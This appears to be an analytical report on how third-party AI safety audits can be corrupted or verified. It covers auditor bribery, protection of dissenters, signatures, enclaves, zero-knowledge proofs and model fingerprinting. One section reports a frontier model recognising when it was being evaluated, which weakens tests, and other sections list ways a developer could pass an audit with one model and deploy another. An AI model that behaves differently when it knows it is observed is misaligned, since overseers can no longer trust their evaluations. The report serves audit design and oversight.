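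Thiokol had first advised in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C). Its management reversed this advice, although its engineers still objected. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the people who decided to launch did not know about the original advice or the engineers' continuing opposition. They also did not clearly understand a warning from another contractor, Rockwell, about ice on the launch pad. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

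Decision-makers saw what looked like agreement to launch Challenger, because Thiokol gave one answer and its managers had changed it to yes. Requiring every organisation to agree does not protect a dissenter whose own managers can overrule them before anyone outside hears the objection. It can make things worse, since everyone waiting for the launch has a reason to pressure whichever organisation is holding it up. NASA (2006) notes that the Presidential Commission named schedule pressure and a weak safety system among the secondary causes of the accident. According to the commission, nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the teleconference with Thiokol.

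Three audit firms working towards a release date could each make the mistake of overruling their own hacking specialist, and the hospital would see three approvals out of three.

### NASA's procedure for dissent

NASA's current protection for dissenters came from the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 (NASA, 2013). The investigators wanted a technical authority with its own funding from headquarters and no responsibility for schedules or costs. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) explains that NASA first tried a system close to this, then settled on one in which engineering and safety staff have separate funding and reporting lines from the project they oversee.

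At NASA, anyone who thinks a decision is seriously wrong can file a Formal Dissent. The two sides first agree on exactly what is in dispute. Each then sets out the risks as it sees them, and someone with authority over the matter decides. The dissenter can appeal up the chain, ultimately to the head of NASA. The technical authority must help the dissenter present the data and document the result. NASA forbids retribution against dissenters.

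To use the procedure, a dissenter needs a sound rationale and must ask for a formal ruling. Ordinary differences of opinion do not qualify. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, training material for an earlier version of the procedure, gives the example "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it."

Even so, the procedure can slow a project down. Hyde and colleagues describe people who delay decisions by threatening to file a dissent, or who keep arguing after they have lost. A filing deadline would limit the first problem.

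It is unclear how well such procedures work. NASA's training material mentions many cases in which dissent led to improvements, but *Stifling Dissent*, a report on American government agencies by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found few public success stories. Both could be true, since an agency that quietly fixes a problem may never publicise it. POGO also distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of a dissent from those that investigate it and reach a conclusion. NASA's is the second kind. An AI auditor's specialist would also need an investigation, because telling a lead auditor again about an attack they already know of wouldn't help.

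### What it costs to buy a vote

An auditor that signs against its own evidence defects, meaning it departs from the agreed procedure. Whether the auditor benefits depends partly on the voting rule.

Suppose the claim is false, and each of three auditors independently has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly approving it, as before. An auditor who rejects the claim might still sell its approval for at least as much as it expects to lose. If it has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, and would then lose $20 million in business, its price is $2 million. The payment could take the form of a consulting contract. A developer that reads the draft verdicts can buy only the votes it needs:

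| Auditors who reject the claim | How often this happens | Cost of a pass under unanimity | Cost of a pass under majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | $0 | $0 |
| One | 9.6% | $2 million | $0 |
| Two | 38.4% | $4 million | $2 million |
| Three | 51.2% | $6 million | $4 million |

On average, a pass costs the developer $4.8 million under unanimity and $2.8 million under majority rule. If the developer can afford only one vote, 10.4 per cent of false claims pass under unanimity and 48.8 per cent under majority rule. In general, buying *m* votes turns a *k*-of-*n* rule into a (*k* − *m*)-of-*n* rule, so unanimity among three auditors with one bought vote is only as strict as majority rule with none.

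When a single auditor objects under a unanimity rule, all the bribery and pressure falls on that auditor. This is a weak reason to prefer majority rule, because the developer could then ignore the objection without consequence.

These prices are tiny for a frontier developer. If a month's delay would cost it $100 million, it could easily afford to buy all three votes. The risk of exposure may deter it more. If each auditor has a 30 per cent chance of reporting the offer, approaching three instead of one raises the risk of exposure from 30 to 66 per cent. Unanimity helps here too, because the developer has to approach more auditors.

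Hiding the drafts from the developer also makes bribery less effective. If the developer has to choose whom to bribe before it knows who objects, bribing one auditor gets only 4 per cent of false claims approved under unanimity, instead of 10.4 per cent. This is another reason for auditors to submit sealed verdicts first.

A developer can also replace auditors who reach unfavourable verdicts, which can let more false claims pass even if everyone is honest. Suppose it may replace each of the three auditors once after an unfavourable draft. Each position on the panel then has a 36 per cent chance of approving a false claim, and the share of false claims that pass under unanimity rises from 0.8 to 4.7 per cent. With up to four replacements for each position, the share rises to 30 per cent.

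If approval must be unanimous, an auditor could also misuse its veto by refusing to approve a true claim until the developer offered it a bigger contract. With three auditors and majority rule, the developer would not need that auditor's approval if the other two approved the claim.

Under majority rule, an auditor who knows that the other two approve cannot change the result by objecting. If nobody will publish its objection, objecting risks its relationship with the developer without any benefit, so it may as well sign. If lone objectors always go along with the others, three approvals reduce the chance that the claim is false to only about 10 per cent for a hospital that was undecided beforehand, compared with 1 per cent if each auditor reports its own verdict.

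### Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to a summary that it co-wrote and endorsed in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Apollo got access to an early version of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, meaning no flagrant behaviour against the developer's intentions. But the model often mentioned that it might be in a test, so Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. Apollo declined because these would have taken a significant amount of time.

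Anthropic had published the system card by 6 February, at most 13 days after Apollo first got access. Charnock and colleagues recommend at least 20 business days for an evaluation.

Accountants would call Apollo's decision a disclaimer. Nothing in the summary suggests that Apollo and Anthropic had quarrelled or that Anthropic had withheld anything. Apollo also stated that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Without that statement, many readers would probably have treated "no egregious misalignment" as a pass.

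AISI had a similar problem but did report results. In three working days testing an early version of the model, it found no attempts to sabotage safety research. The model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, but when asked which of two conversations was a test, it was right 80 per cent of the time. AISI warned that the model might therefore behave differently in real use. Both decisions seem defensible because AISI reported only what it had observed in a few scenarios, while Apollo avoided a broader judgement that its tests could not support.

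*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post, criticises Anthropic for treating Apollo's lack of a result as a procedural footnote rather than a warning. This is partly fair, because a model that recognises tests makes everyone's tests less informative, including Anthropic's own. But Anthropic did investigate the problem by suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested, and concluded that recognising tests might modestly reduce the model's bad behaviour in them. This work was useful, but it meant the developer was answering a question its outside evaluator had left open.

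Summaries of the evidence can also omit that an auditor declined to give a verdict. METR (2026) quotes Anthropic's later claim that its alignment assessment, which drew partly on "external testing", found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. The claim is consistent with what Apollo saw, but it would be a mistake to count Apollo as supporting it.

Any k-of-n rule must specify how to count an auditor who gives no verdict. If the developer can leave that auditor out, two approvals and one declined verdict become two out of two, and the share of false claims that pass under unanimity rises from 0.8 to 4 per cent. A developer could arrange this by giving its strictest auditor too little time to reach a verdict. A declined verdict should count as a non-approval, which would give the developer a reason to allow more time.

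Apollo's case is unusually well documented. There seems to be no public example of an auditor resigning from work for a frontier developer over a disagreement. This may never have happened, or an auditor who resigned may not have been free to say so.

### What dissenters are free to say

Brundage and colleagues note that developers typically grant access to non-public information under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. METR's publication terms have ranged from letting the developer block some conclusions to giving it no right of approval. An auditor with restrictive terms can refuse to sign, but may be unable to explain why or even to reveal that the developer hired it.

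Auditors could refuse any contract that does not let them publish who hired them, whether they finished the work and whether they approved the claim. Publishing these facts would not reveal a trade secret or help an attacker.

Whistleblower laws are only a partial answer. U.S. law rewards some people who report securities violations, but not those who learned of the violation through a required financial audit, if submitting the information would be contrary to Section 10A. Lawmakers presumably did not want auditors to hold back their discoveries to collect a reward. The exclusion is reasonable for financial auditors, who have another route to the SEC, but AI auditors do not yet have an equivalent route.

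Dissenters may also lack protection because of who employs them. A law that protects only a developer's employees would not cover a specialist at an audit firm or its subcontractor. Some government agencies have a similar gap. POGO found that while some let contractors' staff use their dissent channels, others admit only their own employees.

### Protecting the dissenter

Publishing the vote count would be the easiest remedy. The hospital would learn that a claim had passed by two votes to one. But it would not learn why the third auditor objected, and a vote count would not have revealed the disagreement inside Thiokol.

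A minority report would give the dissenter's reasons, as Article 28 requires when joint financial auditors disagree. Other teams could then try to repeat the attack. The public version would have to leave out how the attack works, so the dissenter, not the developer, should confirm that the summary is fair. Specialists and subcontractors should also be able to write minority reports, perhaps subject to a test like NASA's to screen out minor complaints.

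A ban on replacing an auditor mid-engagement would prevent the rise from 0.8 to 4.7 per cent in the example above. It would need an exception for auditors who turn out to be incompetent or to have a conflict of interest, and an outside body should decide when the exception applies. A developer could still decline to hire the auditor again the following year. With a public notice like Item 4.01, the hospital would at least know that the auditor had changed and whether there had been a disagreement.

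The last remedy is direct access to a board committee or a regulator. Section 10A makes a company's audit committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and paying the financial auditor and for settling disagreements between the auditor and management. The committees that AI companies have promised under the White House accord could do the same for safety auditors. They can see confidential material and act quickly, but their members may want the model released. A regulator would be under less pressure to favor release, but it would need unredacted reports and enough expertise to judge them.

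The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO keep its licence if it had properly warned of a weakness, but would not necessarily protect an employee whose warning the IVO had overruled.

If lawmakers adopt only one of these remedies, direct access to a regulator looks best, provided that individual specialists can use it without their firm's permission. Thiokol's engineers had made their objection clear to their managers, but they needed a way to reach the people deciding on the launch.

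## How can outsiders check that an attestation is genuine and still valid?

Suppose the audit of the cyberattack claim went well, nobody silenced a dissenter, and the developer sends the hospital a PDF in which an auditor confirms that the model solved only 2 of 40 hacking tasks. Before relying on it, the hospital needs answers to five questions:

1. Did this auditor really sign the report?
2. Did the auditor run the tests as the report describes?
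3. Is the audited model the one the hospital is about to connect?
4. Does the conclusion still hold?
5. Was the auditor competent?

Outsiders can use cryptography to verify who signed an attestation, and it can help show what the auditor tested and which model is in use. They have to rely mostly on institutions to judge whether the auditor was competent and whether the conclusion still holds.

### Signatures and public logs

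To sign reports digitally, an auditor needs a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone can look up. Software turns the report into a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even a comma, and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. The hospital can check the signature with the public key. If the developer has changed "12 of 40" to "2 of 40", the check fails. The hospital still has to be sure that the public key belongs to the auditor, so a regulator should publish the keys of recognised auditors.

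A panel can use a threshold signature, which requires at least *k* of *n* key holders to take part in signing. For a 2-of-3 rule, the panel's private key can be thought of as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Each auditor holds a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but one point alone reveals nothing about the key. A 3-of-3 rule uses a parabola instead, because it takes three points to determine one. In practice, each auditor uses its own point to compute part of a signature, and the parts are combined, so nobody has to assemble the whole key.

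A developer therefore cannot present one auditor's approval as the panel's. But many threshold signatures look the same whichever auditors made them, so the hospital could not tell whether the third auditor had rejected the claim or was unavailable. Each auditor should also sign its own verdict, including a rejection.

Auditors can then file their verdicts in a transparency log, a public list designed to make secret edits detectable. The operator hashes every entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one final hash covers the whole list. Changing an old entry would change the final hash. In a log of a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a particular attestation is included. A dishonest operator could show different lists to different people, so outsiders need to compare the final hashes they receive. Web browsers already use such logs to help expose fraudulent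 website certificates.

A log could also make opinion shopping harder. If auditors had to file a notice before starting work, a developer that hired five and published one favourable report would leave four notices with no matching report. The same log could hold sealed verdicts. Each auditor would combine its verdict with a long random number, file a hash of the result, and reveal the verdict and number after the others had filed. Without the random number, anyone could work out the verdict early by hashing "pass" and "fail" and checking which hash matched.

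Signatures and logs prove who signed exactly what text, and by when, but not whether the text is true. Arthur Andersen really did sign off on Enron's false accounts, and an auditor who invented all 40 test results could still sign and log them correctly.

### Running the test in a secure enclave

An auditor can provide evidence that the tests took place by running them in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip can also sign a statement of what software it is running, called a hardware attestation. This statement does not include a verdict on the developer's claim.

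Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit that works roughly as follows:

1. The enclave starts, and the chip records a hash of the software it loads, called a measurement. The enclave also creates a fresh pair of keys.
2. The chip signs the measurement and the enclave's new public key, using a secret key that outsiders cannot extract.
3. The developer and the auditor check this signature and compare the measurement with that of software they trust.
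4. The developer uploads the model, and the auditor uploads the test code and questions. Both encrypt their files so that only the enclave can open them.
5. The enclave hashes the files, runs the test and produces a single overall result.
6. The chip signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, code and questions to that result, and the statement goes into a transparency log.
7. A reader checks the signature and the hashes.

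The auditor never sees the model's weights, and the developer never sees the questions, so it cannot train on them.

A measurement is useful only if people know which software it stands for. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same file and the same measurement. If somebody has swapped the software, a single honest person can expose the swap by compiling the published code and reporting that the measurements don't match.

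For the cyberattack claim, a hardware attestation could show that a particular model solved 2 of 40 particular tasks, but not that the tasks were hard enough or that the score reflected the model's full ability. Some realistic tests might be impossible to run in an enclave. AISI's hacking test used internet access, whereas the software in an enclave has to restrict outgoing messages to protect both sides' secrets.

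### Three trials of secure enclaves

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small public model, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, on general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. The enclave ran on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip outside an enclave. By their figures, each token cost about 48 times as much in the enclave as on the graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times leaves out the enclave and compares an ordinary processor with the graphics chip. The researchers think a version using graphics chips might cost only about five times as much as normal use.

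A bigger worry is that the model had to be compressed to fit into the enclave. The compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed one, which also had more room for context. The design lets a developer submit a compressed copy for audit and then deploy the full model, with a hardware attestation that the copy came from the original. An audit of dangerous abilities could therefore understate them, because the deployed model may be more capable than the one the auditor tested.

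In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tried out an enclave on a graphics chip with staff from Anthropic and AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that moving the data and running the test took 71 seconds of the 28-minute session. The participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call. The enclave should slow a graphics chip by less than 5 per cent, so hardware was not the main obstacle.

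In the 2024 trial, neither side put a real secret into the enclave. The model was GPT-2, an old public model, and the test data were five rows of a public biology dataset. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial therefore missed the central goal, which was for two organisations to protect their actual secrets from each other.

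Google DeepMind took that step in August 2026 (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested one of the company's private models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on questions they kept secret from Google. AVERI's questions came from MLCommons, which develops benchmarks, and covered subjects such as cyberattacks, weapons and self-harm.

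Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, OpenMined or the testers, acknowledge this trial's limits. Outsiders could not inspect all of the code, because rewriting the model's software to use only public components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also could not fully reproduce the operating system from its source code. Most importantly, the enclave was in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the hardware attestation. An enclave protects its users from the cloud provider unless the provider colludes with the chip's manufacturer, but here the provider also owned the model under test.

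The trial showed that two organisations will entrust real secrets to an enclave, but a sceptical hospital could not yet check an audit run this way. Trask and colleagues published neither the scores nor the number of questions. AVERI's staff also decrypted and judged the model's answers themselves, so the chip's attestation could not cover that judgement. Later trials could use a cloud that belongs to neither side. NIST, the US federal standards institute, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations to inform voluntary standards.

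### Zero-knowledge proofs of test results

A zero-knowledge proof does not require trust in a chip manufacturer. The developer publishes a commitment to its model, which fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, the developer produces a mathematical proof that the committed model gave that answer to that question. A reader can usually check the proof in seconds.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how a developer can prove that a model's calculations were done correctly. Software rewrites the calculations as a huge set of equations, and the developer proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. Much of a model's work consists of long sums. The checker sends a series of random challenges instead of repeating a sum, and each round halves the number of terms left to consider. A sum of about a billion terms takes only 30 rounds, and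 a developer that cheated would almost certainly fail.

Producing the proof takes the most computation. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) was the first to package such proofs into attestations of test results for many kinds of model. Proving one token from a language model with only 250,000 parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) took 46 minutes. Researchers have since made proofs much faster. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) can prove whole answers, and *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) reduces the work by proving only a sample of the model's calculations. Xia and colleagues report results for the earlier system zkLLM and for a company called Attestable. The systems ran on different hardware and with different settings, so their results are only roughly comparable.

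| System | Parameters in the model | What it proved | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 | One token | 46 minutes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | One pass over a prompt of 2,048 tokens | 13 minutes |
| Gailly and colleagues, 2026 | 270 million | Whole answers | 86 tokens a minute |
| Attestable, 2026 | 31 billion | Answers to one request at a time | 53 tokens a second |
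| Lim and Yong, 2026 | 70 billion | 5 of the 163 parts of one calculation | 21 minutes |

The agreed test for the cyberattack claim has 40 tasks with 50 attempts each. If the model writes 100,000 tokens in each attempt, the developer must produce proofs for 200 million tokens. That would take more than four years at Gailly and colleagues' speed, but 44 days on a single chip at Attestable's. With 44 chips, it might take about a day. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI in use, still rated these proofs as needing research and development in September, and found that none of the four vendors it examined sold them. That rating is probably still right for frontier models, which are much larger, but the computation the proofs require is falling quickly.

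Sampling saves time but provides much less assurance. Lim and Yong's system first commits to the values that pass between the 163 parts, then proves the first part, the last part and three others chosen at random. If exactly one of the other 161 parts is false, the chance of catching it is 3/161, or 1.9 per cent. Catching a repeated fault with 95 per cent probability would take 160 independent checks. The random choice must also come from a source outside the developer's control, after the developer has committed to the values. Otherwise the developer could keep trying new fakes until the sample missed the false part, and each try took only 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2.

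A valid proof can also mislead people about the model. The proof usually covers a version of the model with rounded numbers, and in one of Lim and Yong's tests that version chose the same next token as the original only about 85 per cent of the time. Xia and colleagues warn that a provider could choose a large model's weights so that it behaves like a much smaller one without invalidating the proof. A developer could do this to pass the hacking test, then sell a more capable model. South and colleagues point out that the attestation is only as useful as the test it covers.

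### Matching the audited model to the one in use

The auditor can record a hash of the audited model's weights, but the hospital cannot compute the same hash, because it only sends questions to the developer's computers and reads the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that a service could differ from its description by using a smaller model, a compressed one, one with extra training, or one from a different family. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a third of the services tested were running something other than the published weights of the Llama model they claimed to offer.

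The best solution would be for the developer to serve the model from an enclave. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, every answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the audited model and its test result. Microsoft already runs a similar service and, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), publishes which versions of the model, the software and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) it has approved. Including the system prompt matters because changing it can weaken a model's safeguards without changing the model's weights.

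Without an enclave, the hospital can use a behavioural fingerprint, a set of questions that different models tend to answer differently. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asks about facts so obscure that a model often gets them wrong, but gives the same wrong answer each time. In tests on 16 commercial services, the method detected all 155 substitutions by models that were cheaper or in the same price range, and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged services. It also found that 7 of 28 resellers' services did not match the models they advertised. Checking GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67.

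At that price a hospital could check its model every week, using answers the auditor recorded during the audit. But it should repeat any failed check before accusing the developer. If each check has a 5 per cent false alarm rate and the errors are independent, a year of weekly checks has a 93 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm.

Fingerprints are much better at detecting a different model than at detecting a less safe version of the same one. Fang and colleagues made theirs insensitive to changes in the system prompt and other settings so that honest resellers would pass. A developer could therefore loosen those settings after the audit and still match the fingerprint. Extra training that removed a safeguard might also leave the model's knowledge of obscure facts intact. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that for existing fingerprints, the closest match to a modified model is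 often the original.

*API-TAIL* (2026) instead measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, which requires the auditor to have that model's weights. With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, it usually caught services that secretly answered one request in ten with another model. The previous release of the same model, served on the developer's own platform, was harder to detect. When the requests used the default sampling settings, as a typical user's would, the method detected the substitution only 7 per cent of the time, even if the old release wrote a quarter of the answers. With fixed settings and short answers, it detected the substitution 78 per cent of the time. This is worrying because an updated release is also what a hospital is most likely to receive after an audit.

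### Expiry dates and withdrawal

If a developer has a 10 per cent chance each month of changing something that affects the auditor's conclusion, the chance of at least one such change is 27 per cent after three months and 72 per cent after a year. An annual audit would therefore probably be out of date by its final months. Without other safeguards, the attestation would have to expire after a month to keep that chance at or below 10 per cent.

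Brundage and colleagues suggest combining three kinds of check. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as how the company makes decisions. A new release or serious incident would trigger an extra review. Software would continuously monitor things that change fast, such as settings. Findings would lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer held. Some commercial schemes already retest on a schedule. Desai describes a new offering that combines a SOC 2 report with a certificate for AI agents and repeats the technical tests every quarter.

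An attestation needs both an expiry date and a list of changes that suspend it. The date protects the hospital from changes that nobody reports, and the list covers changes that cannot wait until the expiry date. For the cyberattack claim, a withdrawal procedure might work like this:

1. The developer tells the auditor before it makes a change on the list, such as retraining the model.
2. The auditor immediately marks the attestation as suspended in the public log.
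3. The auditor repeats the tests that the change could affect.
4. The auditor then restores the attestation for the new version or withdraws it, and gives a reason.

The developer should not decide whether a change is material, because the developer loses sales while the attestation is suspended. If every small update counted as material, there would be many needless suspensions, so the auditor could approve certain kinds of change in advance, such as spelling corrections in the interface.

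Withdrawing an attestation works only if the people relying on it find out. The old PDF will still carry a valid digital signature, so the hospital's software should check the log, perhaps daily, and treat the attestation as suspended if it cannot get a recent answer. Under the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, an IVO could tell officials that a favourable finding no longer holds, and the hospital might not find out. A public entry marked only "suspended" would solve much of this problem without revealing a weakness to attackers.

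### Accreditation, inspections and repeat tests

Accreditation checks whether an audit firm has the skills and procedures to do the work. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a firm that sells compliance audits, told Fathom that accreditors should oversee audit firms and make sure they all follow the right rules. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers of accreditation, with endorsements for specialities. A firm endorsed for biology then couldn't use its general reputation to win a hacking audit. But accreditation doesn't show whether a firm did good work in a particular audit.

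Inspectors can check whether an auditor had enough evidence for its opinion by examining finished audits. In the United States, the PCAOB inspects the largest auditors of public companies every year and most others at least every three years. In 39 per cent of the audits its staff reviewed in 2024, down from 46 per cent in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The companies' accounts may still have been right, and the rate for all audits may be lower because inspectors choose many audits that look risky. Still, financial auditors often fall short despite settled rules and decades of practice, so AI auditors probably will too.

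Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It would be a non-profit that could revoke bad auditors' accreditation, and government would give final approval to its standards. Being outside government might help it keep up with the technology. It would also need the power to read unredacted reports and raw test records, because an inspector who saw only the published summary could check little more than an outsider such as a hospital could.

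The body would also need to repeat some tests, as the back-checks did in Gujarat. There are too few frontier audits to learn much from repeating one in five of them, but inspectors could repeat a random part of every audit. Suppose they rerun 8 of the 40 hacking tasks and always recognise an invented result. If the auditor invented the results of 10 tasks, the chance that at least one is in the sample is

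1 − C(30, 8) / C(40, 8) ≈ 0.92

or 92 per cent. If the auditor invented only two, the chance falls to 36 per cent. Repeat tests are therefore good at exposing an auditor who skipped much of the work, but not one who changed a couple of results to get below the limit. Inspectors should also add tasks of their own, in case the original ones were badly chosen.

Staffing such a body would be difficult, since only a few hundred people do this work full-time. Some inspectors would have to examine former colleagues, or firms that might later hire them. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI companies, donors, investors and insurers pay for published studies of audit quality. Money from AI companies should go through a fund the companies do not control, or the studies would have the same conflict of interest as the audits.

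### Does this only move the trust one step back?

The hospital first had to trust the developer, then the auditor, and now has to trust a chip manufacturer or an inspector whom somebody else will have to check. This chain has to stop somewhere, but it can stop with people who have less reason to lie or whose lies are easier to detect. An inspector who catches half of all bad audits halves the number that go undetected, even if nobody inspects the inspector.

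The chip manufacturer has little interest in whether one model passes a hacking test. Trask and colleagues also point out that the manufacturer's secret software is the same for every customer, so whoever runs the computer cannot use it to target a particular audit. People have still found flaws in the chips. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from different manufacturers. If each of three chips independently had a 5 per cent chance of a flaw that an attacker could exploit, the attacker would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being able to fake all three results. But using three chips instead of one would raise the chance that at least one would leak the model or the questions from 5 to 14 per cent.

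The objection is stronger when the new layer depends on the same people as the old one. Google's trial still required much trust in Google itself. An "auditor of auditors" whose staff and methods came from the audit firms could also miss the same problems as those firms.

These checks also cannot show whether the 40 tasks were a good measure of the danger to hospitals. At present, mostly the auditor judges that, because the questions are secret. Once a set of questions is retired, the auditor could publish those that would not help an attacker and show the rest to outside experts. If the experts found the tasks too easy, the hospital would at least know how far to trust that auditor's next report.
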